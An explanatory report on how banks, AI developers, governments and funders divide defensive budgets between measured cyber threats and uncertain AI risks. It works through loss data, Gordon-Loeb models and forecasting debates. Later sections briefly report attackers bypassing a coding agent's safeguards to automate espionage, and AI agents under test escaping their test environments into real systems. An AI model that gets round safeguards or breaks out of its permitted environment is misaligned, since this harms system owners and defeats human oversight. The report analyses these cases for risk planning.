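# Dividing defensive effort between measured current threats and uncertain future AI risks

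## The choice, who faces it, and the concepts it needs

Anyone who pays for defence, whether a bank, a government or a charitable foundation, has to divide limited money and staff among threats they understand to very different degrees. A *current threat*, such as card fraud, has enough recorded incidents for an analyst to estimate how often it happens and how much harm it does. An *emerging threat* has few or no recorded incidents, so beliefs about its likelihood and harm rest on argument, tests or expert judgment. Many of the emerging threats that funders now have to consider, such as attacks that AI systems plan and carry out with little human help, come from advances in artificial intelligence.

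Take a bank with $8m to divide between one current threat and one emerging threat. If the bank does nothing, the current threat has an expected loss of $64m, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The emerging threat has an expected loss of E, and all the bank's advisers will commit to is that E lies between $1m and $64m. Spending z million dollars on a threat divides its expected loss by 1 + z, so $1m halves the loss and $3m cuts it to a quarter. If x million goes to the current threat and the rest to the emerging one, the expected loss that remains, in millions of dollars, is

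64 / (1 + x) + E / (9 − x).

The numbers are fictitious. Putting all $8m into the current threat leaves about $8.1m of expected loss if E is $1m, and about $71.1m if E is $64m. An even split leaves $13.0m or $25.6m. The even split therefore costs the bank about $5m at the low end of the range and saves it more than $45m at the high end, and it has the lower expected loss whenever E is above roughly $7m. But nobody knows whether E is above or below that figure, and these are only two of the possible splits. The bank still has to decide how much of the $8m to spend on a threat nobody has measured.

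Real banks faced a version of this question in late 2026. In *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) wrote that frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) could find critical vulnerabilities and develop working exploits on their own, which reduces the expertise, time and resources an attacker needs. Yong also expected defenders to benefit by finding vulnerabilities and detecting attacks faster. Much of that defensive capability comes from the companies that build the models, and banks have complained about the cost. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase likened it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists," according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorted AI risks by how far they had already led to harm.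 It reported that crime, false information and failures in critical systems were already causing harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained poorly understood, even after cases in which frontier models crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems.

### Four decision-makers

A company's security team counts only the company's own losses, defends only the company's own systems, and usually argues once a year for a budget that is often not growing. Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reported a survey of 500 US security executives by the research firm IANS, in which median budget growth was flat and 55% of respondents had held their budgets level or cut them. When a budget is flat, money for an emerging threat has to come from another defence. In the same survey, 69% of respondents named AI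 as a focus for any new money, but this is weak evidence of spending on emerging threats, since much of the money probably buys AI tools for ordinary security work (91% said the technology made their teams more productive). Large companies may have more room in their budgets. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* described big buyers significantly raising planned spending on systems that monitor employees' use of AI and on models that detect vulnerabilities.

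For an AI developer, the scarce resource is compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a laboratory that in the baseline case uses 50% of its compute for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. The developer's problem differs from the bank's because work on the emerging threat competes mainly with progress and revenue, rather than with defence against a better-recorded danger. It also differs in who bears the loss, because the danger in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, which would affect everyone. Gan's baseline scenario takes only 18 months to go from automated coding to systems that outperform top experts. Developers have sometimes fixed the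 safety share in advance. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligent AI with human intentions.

Governments and the public authorities that act for them count losses across a whole society, can plan over decades, and can make others spend. Colliander (2026), in *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*, reported that on 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, head of supervision at the European Central Bank, called on the chief executives of about 110 banks to submit action plans against AI-related cyber threats by 31 October. Such a request can change how the banks divide their budgets while requiring almost no spending by the authority. But governments are not necessarily better informed. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for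 reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Governments therefore face what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

A philanthropic funder has no losses of its own to prevent and no power to give orders, but it can pay for work that no company would profit from and wait a long time for the result. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed $336m to AI safety research. They object that such priorities draw attention from present harms, while Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that present and future harms share root causes. A funder can also pay for knowledge instead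 of defence, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives research funders the task of reducing the uncertainties that matter most to everyone else's decisions.

### The concepts

*Expected loss* puts threats that differ in likelihood and size on one scale. A one-in-ten chance of losing $640m and a certain loss of $64m both have an expected loss of $64m. The bank may well not regard these as equal, because only the first could ruin it, and expected loss does not reflect that difference.

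The *marginal return* on a defence is the reduction in expected loss that the next dollar buys. It usually falls as spending rises, because a sensible defender makes the cheap and effective fixes first. In the bank example, the first million spent on the current threat cuts its expected loss by $32m, from $64m to $32m. The second million cuts it by about $10.7m and the eighth by only about $0.9m. The best use of the next million therefore depends on both the size of each threat and how much the bank has already spent on it.

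A decision-maker faces *risk* when they know the probabilities, and *ambiguity* when they don't or when several sets of probabilities look credible. Betting on a fair coin involves risk, and betting on a bent coin that nobody has tossed involves ambiguity. The bank's current threat is close to the fair coin, and E is close to the bent one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and claims that nobody can even list all the harmful events from frontier AI that would need probabilities, because some have never happened and nobody has thought of them. If that is right, the bank's range of $1m to $64m gives the advisers too much credit, because they must have left out some harmful events.

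Expert judgment can narrow ambiguity, but experts' estimates can be hard to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The experts distributed probabilities across levels of harm in two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations. The scenario descriptions were brief, and the study acknowledges that different experts may have pictured different policies, which adds noise to the comparison between the two. Anyone dividing a budget needs that comparison to estimate how much harm the mitigations would prevent.

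Defences also differ in whether they make a loss less likely (*self-protection*) or smaller if it happens (*self-insurance*). The economists Ehrlich and Becker drew this distinction in 1972, and Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied it to whole countries. For cyber risk, Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, lists firewalls, access controls and phishing training as self-protection, and backups, disaster recovery and incident response as self-insurance. If the bank faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $640m, halving either the chance or the amount cuts the expected loss from $64m to $32m, so the rule of dividing by 1 + z can represent either kind of defence. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) points out, though, that safety measures often change the probability and the size of a loss together. The distinction is still useful for emerging threats, because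 a good backup helps against many kinds of attack, including some that the bank failed to foresee, whereas a phishing filter helps against phishing.

*Lead time* is the time between paying for a defence and having it work. The European Central Bank gave its banks almost four months just to submit a plan, and they would need more time to buy equipment, hire people and test the result. If a defence takes two years to build, it can't stop an attack that comes after one. This is the main reason to consider spending on a threat before any incidents have been recorded, and it comes up often in arguments about advanced AI. Loi and colleagues, who criticise those arguments, quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's warning that some solutions "need to be started well in advance."

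### Why "current" does not mean "measured"

Treating the choice as one between the present and the future causes confusion, as Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. Researchers who called an AI issue "near-term" or "long-term" were mixing up four separate matters: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An effect can be uncertain and still arrive soon. Today's systems can also have effects that last for decades, as when automated decisions entrench an injustice, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that a two-way division would lead researchers to neglect such cases.

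Some harms are clearly happening but poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remained limited. Suppose criminals clone an executive's voice to get a payment approved. The bank may know of several such cases, perhaps including one of its own, and still not know the yearly rate. Because current and emerging threats are defined by the record of past cases, voice cloning belongs nearer to the emerging side until the bank has enough cases to estimate a rate, even though it is happening today.

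A tester can also measure part of a threat before it has caused any loss. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The World Internet Conference notes that frontier models have also carried out multistep attacks on their own in cyber ranges, which are controlled practice networks, but without active defenders. A bank could run the same kind of test on a copy of its own systems. The bank would learn something about what an attacker could do, which is one ingredient of E, but not how many attackers will try or how much it would lose if an attack succeeded. Test scores are an imperfect guide even to capability, since Bengio and colleagues found that a model's performance before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or danger in the real world.

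### Four answers

Most positions on how to divide the money are versions of four answers, and the bank example gives a way to test them against each other.

- Follow the data, and spend where recorded losses justify it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes this line on AI governance, putting observable harms to jobs and public knowledge ahead of speculative ones, and a bank that agreed would put most or all of its $8m into the current threat.

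- Maximize expected value, which means putting a probability on each credible value of E, however rough, and choosing the split with the lowest total expected loss. Loi and colleagues object that this arithmetic ideally works with observed frequencies, whereas probabilities for unprecedented AI developments come from polling experts for their personal judgments.

- Guard against the worst case, which for the bank means planning as though E were $64m. The usual defence of this answer in AI policy is that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much, to which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* replies that excessive precaution takes resources from present problems, and that people easily overlook this cost because it is diffuse and delayed.

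- Spread the money across views, giving each credible view of the threat some share of the budget so that no single mistake decides the whole outcome. The bank would then probably end up with a split that none of those views recommends.

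## Estimating losses from current and emerging threats

Whichever of these answers the bank prefers, it needs a figure, or at least a range, for each threat. For the current threat, an analyst starts with records of past losses and corrects their known faults, which are large enough to change a budget. The emerging threat has almost no records, so the analyst has to build an estimate from parts, such as how many attackers will try and how likely each stage of an attack is to work.

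### From records to an expected loss

Most loss data come from four sources: complaints that victims file with police forces and consumer agencies, surveys of breached companies by research firms and security vendors, insurance claims, and databases of AI incidents kept by a few research groups. Complaints cover only the victims who noticed the crime and reported it. Insurance claims record amounts that an insurer has checked and paid, but only for insured firms, and only for losses between the policy's deductible and its limit. AI incident databases draw heavily on news coverage, so their counts rise when journalists cover AI more as well as when AI does more harm.

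The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the usual starting point for estimating cybercrime losses in the United States. It compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losses of $20.877bn in 2025, up 26% on 2024. The bureau published these figures in April 2026, so a bank using them to set its budget in December 2026 is relying on data that includes losses from almost two years earlier.

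| Crime type | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | AI-related losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649m | $632m |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047m | $30m |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2,135m | $19m |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216m | $10m |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32m | $0 |
| All crime types | 1,008,597 | $20,877m | $893m |

Incident counts alone would mislead the bank. Phishing drew the most complaints, but the average reported loss was only about $1,100. A business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, cost about $123,000 on average. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so when a phishing email leads to a fraudulent payment, the loss may well be recorded under the payment fraud rather than phishing. A better phishing filter could therefore prevent much larger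 losses than those recorded under phishing.

The AI column is weaker evidence than the others. The FBI applies the label whenever a complaint refers to AI, which would cover a cloned voice but also a fake fund that promised to trade with AI. The total leaves out victims who never realised that AI was involved, and the bureau thinks many victims of investment scams are in this group. The FBI's comparison tables have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no basis for calculating a growth rate from the $893m.

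Under-reporting affects every figure in the table. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated true losses at $148.2bn, about seven times the FBI's total. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud ($6.3bn) and for crimes involving cryptocurrency are also about seven times the FBI's. It seems to have applied one multiplier throughout, which raises every loss but leaves AI's share at about 4%. If victims find AI-enabled fraud harder to recognise than other fraud, its multiplier should be higher. The bank needs to know each threat's share of losses more than the total, and a uniform multiplier can't improve the estimates of those shares.

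Estimates of ransomware losses depend heavily on which costs a source includes. The FBI's figure works out at only about $9,000 per complaint because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and outside help, and because some victims report no amount at all. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) quotes IBM's figure of $4.88m for the average cost of a data breach in 2024. A breach and a ransomware attack are different events, but that can't explain a gap of more than five hundredfold, and the bank would be wrong to use either number without checking which costs it covers.

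Vendors add their own bias, because companies that sell security gain when customers think breaches are common and expensive. Even when their figures are accurate, they may not support the conclusion a reader is likely to draw. Choi cites IBM's finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. A reader can't conclude from this that the controls work without also knowing what share of organisations without an incident lacked them.

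The Federal Trade Commission collects complaints separately, so its figures are a useful check on the FBI's. It recorded $7.9bn of investment scam losses in 2025, according to AARP, the American association for older people. That is close to the FBI's $8.6bn, and both agencies rank investment scams first. Adding the two figures would double-count any victim who complained to both.

After choosing the data, the analyst multiplies the frequency of losses by their average size. Suppose the bank's own ledger shows 540 frauds a year averaging $20,000 each, or $10.8m. The analyst then corrects for heavy tails, meaning that a few enormous cases make up much of the total. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for a single theft of $1.5bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, about 46 times all the ransomware losses that victims reported to the bureau that year. If the bank has a one-in-100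 chance each year of losing $200m to one fraud, ten years of records have a 90% chance of containing no such case. Including this risk adds $2m to the bank's expected annual loss, bringing it to $12.8m.

The ledger also records only the losses from attacks that got past the bank's defences. If the bank spent $4m on this threat last year, then under the rule from the example that spending divided the loss by five, so the expected loss with no spending would have been $64m. A bank that skipped this step would underestimate the threat from fraud because its fraud team had kept losses low.

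### A statistic that looked measured

An April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management seemed to show that AI-driven ransomware was a current threat. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. The trade press treated this figure as a measurement of AI-driven attacks. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data."

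The number came from a table in the paper, which lists eight ransomware groups whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues classified groups rather than individual attacks, and once they had labelled a group as a user of AI, they counted all of its attacks. The evidence for these labels was weak. For Akira, a group with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes Akira as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the year after the data end. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor.

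The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of these groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense," according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down in November 2025 and posted a notice that it was being updated. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel told critics that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. Those points may all be true, but they do not support the 80.83% figure.

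The FBI's data give a much lower share. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, or 0.4%, mentioned AI. This figure is no more reliable, because a victim usually can't tell whether the attacker used a language model to write the code or choose the target. Neither figure gives a bank a good reason to buy or ignore defences designed for AI attacks. The quickest way to test such a statistic is to pick one counted case and ask what anybody observed about it. For most of the 2,272 attacks, it seems that people observed only the name of the group.

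### Building an estimate from steps

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of data, because serious reactor accidents were too rare to show how often they would happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard solution to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A cybersecurity method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) similarly divides a risk into how often attackers act, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss from a successful attack would be.

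Jackson and colleagues find that these methods fit advanced AI poorly. To build a fault tree, engineers must list the possible failures in advance, which is hard for a general-purpose system in an open environment. The established cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers whose methods are fairly stable, and can't represent AI abilities that change quickly or AI systems that attack on their own. Decomposition is still useful, but the analyst has to expect missing branches and revise the numbers often.

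The most detailed published attempt for cybercrime is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one,

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has to get into the network, run malicious code, move between machines and so on, and the model assumes that failure at any stage ends the attack. The chance of success is then a product,

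P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where each term is the chance of completing a stage given success at the stage before. The conditions matter. An attacker good enough to get in is probably better than average at moving around inside, so an analyst who multiplied average success rates would get too low a number.

Modest help from AI can also greatly increase risk, because the factors that determine risk multiply. An attack with five stages, each 80% likely to succeed, works about 33% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 90%, the attack works about 59% of the time. If AI also increases the number of attackers and the damage they do, those increases multiply the risk further.

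Murray and colleagues first estimated a baseline without AI, using historical data mostly from the years before attackers adopted AI widely. Even this baseline was hard to estimate, because attackers publicise only their successes, victims hide breaches to protect their reputations, and values for the same statistic varied widely between sources.

The next step in the model uses two capability tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. When a new AI system gets a higher score, an analyst can look up the matching estimates without convening the experts again. This is useful because the scores used as the state of the art in the model date from October 2025. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people,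 which matters a great deal in fraud, so the model relies on the assumption that hacking scores are some indication of that ability.

Analysts use expert judgment to estimate real losses from test scores, and the quality of that judgment depends on how they collect it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that Delphi studies keep the group's feedback anonymous and control how the experts interact. Murray and colleagues used a variant in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasoning and estimate again. Each expert made 50 such estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the results reflect the views of a small, partly self-selected group.

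To set a budget, someone eventually has to merge the experts' answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends producing a single probability distribution, preferably by a simple method that combines discussion with mathematical averaging. Murray and colleagues merged their experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each draw uses only one expert's values, so if an expert expects both many attackers and severe damage, those two estimates are multiplied together.

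AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The two decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies, may be artefacts. For most scenarios, the estimates came from a language model simulating experts, which tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the one scenario that people also estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another, far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success at each stage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but the bank could still copy the structure to help its advisers see where they disagree.

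A panel can estimate what an attack would cost once attackers have a certain capability, and forecasters can help estimate when they will have it. Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within months or a few years, such as when an AI system will first reach a given benchmark score. The bank could then weight its scenarios by how likely attackers are to reach each level of capability within its budget year.

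Near misses, such as an intrusion that staff stopped before any money moved, are evidence about the early stages of an attack and can replace some of the experts' guesses. If the bank records 20 intrusions and stops 19 of them, it can roughly estimate how often its later defences hold. If a type of attack has not occurred in ten years and its underlying rate has been constant, that rate is probably below about 0.3 a year (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of years). But a constant rate is not a safe assumption for attacks that depend on AI, so older years without incidents are weak evidence about their current rate.

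### From argument to record

Some AI threats were first recorded in 2025 and 2026. Choi recounts that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a large espionage campaign in which attackers had bypassed the safeguards of its programming agent, Claude Code, and used it to automate major stages of the attack. After the disclosure, an adviser who included an AI-run intrusion in a scenario could cite a real case instead of having to argue that one was possible.

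A single case is weak evidence of how often such campaigns happen. Even if it were the only one in a year, the 95% range for the underlying rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. The record is also almost certainly incomplete. Anthropic could investigate this campaign because the attackers used its product, but no developer can do the same when attackers download a model and run it privately. The number of disclosed campaigns therefore depends partly on which tools attackers choose and on whether developers look for misuse and publish what they find. Espionage is also a poor basis for estimating losses from bank theft, because spies want information and may do no damage that appears in accounts.

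In the break-ins of July to September 2026, AI agents under test got out of their test environments and into real systems without any criminal sending them. The World Internet Conference had described frontier models crossing boundaries in this way. For the bank, this is a separate scenario with its own chain of steps, because the number of attempts would depend on how many agents developers and companies run and how well they contain them, rather than on how many criminals want the bank's money.

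The break-ins don't give a rate either, because an analyst would also need the number of test runs in which an agent could have got out, including the uneventful ones. Even that rate might not carry over to ordinary use, since testers can set tasks that ordinary users would not and can run them thousands of times. Several cases in three months could mean that agents had become more dangerous, that developers were running more tests, or that people had started checking their logs more carefully after the first disclosure. As with a test on a copy of its own systems, the bank learns more about what an agent can do than about how often break-ins will happen or what they would cost.

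### Are unreliable probabilities worth having?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this kind of estimate is worse than useless to governments for the most extreme AI threat, human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction from similar past events, which insurers use to price the risk of car accidents, but extinction from AI has no similar past events. The second is deduction from a reliable theory, such as the physics that connects thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or politics. The third is personal judgment, which they consider guesswork.

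Guesses about the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong record) gave 0.38%. An AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100, even after months of participants trying to persuade each other.

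Past accuracy can't show who is right about very rare events, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes mistakes about them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

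The usual reply is that a decision-maker who refuses to give a number still acts on one. If the bank spends nothing on the emerging threat because nobody can defend a value for E, all $8m goes to the current threat, where the eighth million reduces the expected loss by about $0.9m. Moving that million to the emerging threat would halve E, which is the better use of the money whenever E is above about $1.8m. A bank that spends nothing on the emerging threat therefore makes the same choice as one that is confident E is below about $1.8m, which is a strong claim about a threat it says nobody can measure. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection, that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how the two can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

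The reply works against anyone who has to divide a fixed budget, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor are also mainly concerned with government restrictions on people's freedom. They think these need a justification that the public can examine, and they put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using forecasts, and they favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, which people can check. They advise governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible levels of risk, including a negligible one. Their objection doesn't apply to a bank deciding how to spend its own money on a threat far smaller than extinction. Still, their evidence gives the bank good reason to keep a wide range for E and to distrust an adviser who offers a single figure.

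### The bank's range for E

The bank's advisers reach their range by breaking one scenario, theft by criminals using AI agents, into four factors.

| Factor | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt gets into the bank's systems | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that an intruder then completes a theft | 10% | 40% |
| Loss per theft | $50m | $100m |
| Expected annual loss (E) | $1m | $64m |

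The advisers disagree by only a factor of two about some rows and four about others, but multiplying the rows gives a range whose top is 64 times its bottom. The advisers keep the full range because the four factors probably aren't independent. If the factors were independent, and each was equally likely to be high or low, the chance of all four being high together would be one in 16. But if AI agents turn out to be very good at theft, more criminals will use them, and each attempt will be more likely to succeed.

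To calculate a mean from a range, the bank has to weight the values inside it. Because the estimate comes from multiplying factors, one natural choice is to make each doubling equally likely, so that E is as likely to fall between $1m and $2m as between $32m and $64m. The median is then $8m, and the mean is higher, at about $15.1m, because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones. The human estimates that Murray and colleagues collected were even more lopsided, with a mean above the top of the range that held the middle half of the results.

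The bank should use the mean of E to divide the money. For any given split, the remaining expected loss rises in direct proportion to E, so its average over the credible values of E depends only on their mean. If the bank used the median, an even split would appear to beat spending everything on the current threat by only $0.7m. Averaged over the whole range, the even split is better by about $6.4m, because it does so much better when E is high.

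Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the probabilities in a chain of steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because a few extreme combinations can dominate the average while most of the credible scenarios are fairly safe. That is a fair description of the distribution, and the median is the better guide to which kind of scenario the bank is probably in. But the bank has to commit its money before it knows which scenario that is, so its spending has to account for the bad scenarios as well as the likely ones.

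The mean depends heavily on the weights. If the bank treated each dollar value of E as equally likely, instead of each doubling, the mean would rise from about $15m to $32.5m. Even with equal weight on each doubling, the interval from $32m to $64m has a sixth of the probability but accounts for just over half of the mean. The advisers would therefore do better to debate how likely that interval is than whether the median should be $7m or $9m.

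## Dividing a budget when the estimates are trusted

Suppose the bank trusts its estimates for both threats. It still has to work out how much defence each threat justifies, and what to do if the budget can't cover both. Most work on this problem builds on the model in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which describes one company protecting one set of information against one threat.

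### How much to spend on one threat

Gordon and Loeb start with the *vulnerability* v, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. The potential loss L is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the damage a successful one would do, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), the *breach function*. At the top of the advisers' range for the emerging threat, eight attempts a year at $100m each make L $800m. Each attempt has an 8% chance of success, so vL is $64m. (Gordon and Loeb allow for only one attempt, but the arithmetic is the same with the expected number of attempts.)

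They assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of success, but by less than the dollar before it. The net benefit of spending z is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z.

The company should go on spending as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. The best amount, z*, is therefore the point at which

−S′(z*, v) × L = 1,

where S′ is the rate at which S changes as spending rises. If even the first dollar would save less than a dollar, the best amount is zero.

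To get a number out of this, the company needs to know the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of functions,

S = v / (1 + az)^b and S = v^(az + 1),

where a (above 0) and b (at least 1) measure how productive security spending is. The bank example uses the simplest case, with b equal to 1. The company then minimizes the expected loss that remains plus the money it spends:

vL / (1 + az) + z.

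Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + az)² = avL, so

z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a.

Dividing this amount by the expected loss, vL, gives the share of that loss worth spending, which is (√x − 1) / x, where x is avL. The share peaks at exactly 25%, when x is 4. In the bank example, a is 1 when money is measured in millions, so the current threat alone justifies spending √64 − 1 = $7m, or 11% of its expected loss. Spending an eighth million would reduce the expected loss by less than $1m.

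Larger values of b raise the ceiling, to about 30% when b is 2 and towards 1/e, or about 37%, as b grows without limit. The family S = v^(az + 1) also has a maximum of 1/e. Gordon and Loeb concluded that for both families a company should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, and should usually spend much less. This limit is the 37% rule. A bank that treated it as a target and spent about 37% of $64m on its current threat would spend $23.5m, more than three times the right amount.

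Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable systems shouldn't always get the most money. Under S = v^(az + 1), spending 1/a squares the vulnerability v, which lowers 0.5 to 0.25 but 0.95 only to 0.90. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, the company should spend nothing if v is below about 0.1, because there is little left to prevent, or above about 0.7, because spending barely lowers the vulnerability. So a test in which AI agents easily get into the bank's systems shows that v is high, but not that spending would lower it.

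### Two threats and a fixed budget

With a fixed budget, the bank has to compare the two threats with each other. If the next dollar would save more on one threat than the last dollar is saving on the other, the bank can reduce its total loss by moving a dollar across. It should keep doing this until the marginal returns are equal or one of the threats has no money left. If x million goes to the current threat and y million to the emerging one, the returns are equal when

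64 / (1 + x)² = E / (1 + y)².

Taking square roots of both sides shows that 1 + x and 1 + y should be in proportion to √64 and √E. Because x and y add up to 8, the two terms add up to 10, which gives

1 + x = 80 / (8 + √E) and 1 + y = 10√E / (8 + √E).

If E is $4m, the square roots are 8 and 2, so 1 + x is 8 and 1 + y is 2. The bank therefore spends $7m on the current threat and $1m on the emerging one. The remaining expected loss is $8m from the current threat and $2m from the emerging one, or $10m in total. The same formula gives the best split for other values of E.

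| E | Current threat gets | Emerging threat gets | Remaining expected loss | Saving from one more dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1m | $7.9m | $0.1m | $8.1m | $0.81 |
| $4m | $7.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m | $1.00 |
| $15.1m | $5.7m | $2.3m | $14.1m | $1.41 |
| $32.5m | $4.8m | $3.2m | $18.8m | $1.88 |
| $64m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $25.6m | $2.56 |

The two means of the advisers' range are $15.1m and $32.5m. The second is more than double the first, but choosing one over the other changes the budget split by less than $1m, because the best amount for the emerging threat grows only with the square root of E. When E rises sixteenfold, from $4m to $64m, that amount quadruples.

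The last column shows whether $8m is a sensible budget. If E is $4m, the last dollar saves exactly a dollar, so the bank would choose to spend $8m even if nobody had fixed the total. If E is $64m, another dollar would save $2.56, and the bank should ask for a total of $14m. If E is $1m, the bank should spend $7m on the current threat and return the other $1m.

A bank that has to spend its full $8m budget should ignore the emerging threat only if E is below about $0.79m, which is outside the advisers' range. If the whole budget goes to the current threat, the last dollar saves about $0.79. The first dollar spent on the emerging threat saves $1 if E is $1m, $4 if E is $4m, and so on. The earlier threshold of $1.8m was for moving a whole million. Near the $0.79m threshold, the decision makes little difference. If E is $1m, the best split saves only about $11,000 more than spending everything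 on the current threat.

With a smaller budget, the threshold is much higher, because cheap and effective fixes for the current threat are still available. A bank with $3m should spend it all on the current threat unless E is above $4m, and a bank with $1m should do so unless E is above $16m. If the smaller bank trusted the mean of $15.1m, it should spend nothing on the emerging threat. *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks* reaches a similar conclusion with different breach functions, based on the theory of networks. In that model, a firm with a limited budget does better to put most or all of it into defence against either targeted or opportunistic attacks than to spread it widely.

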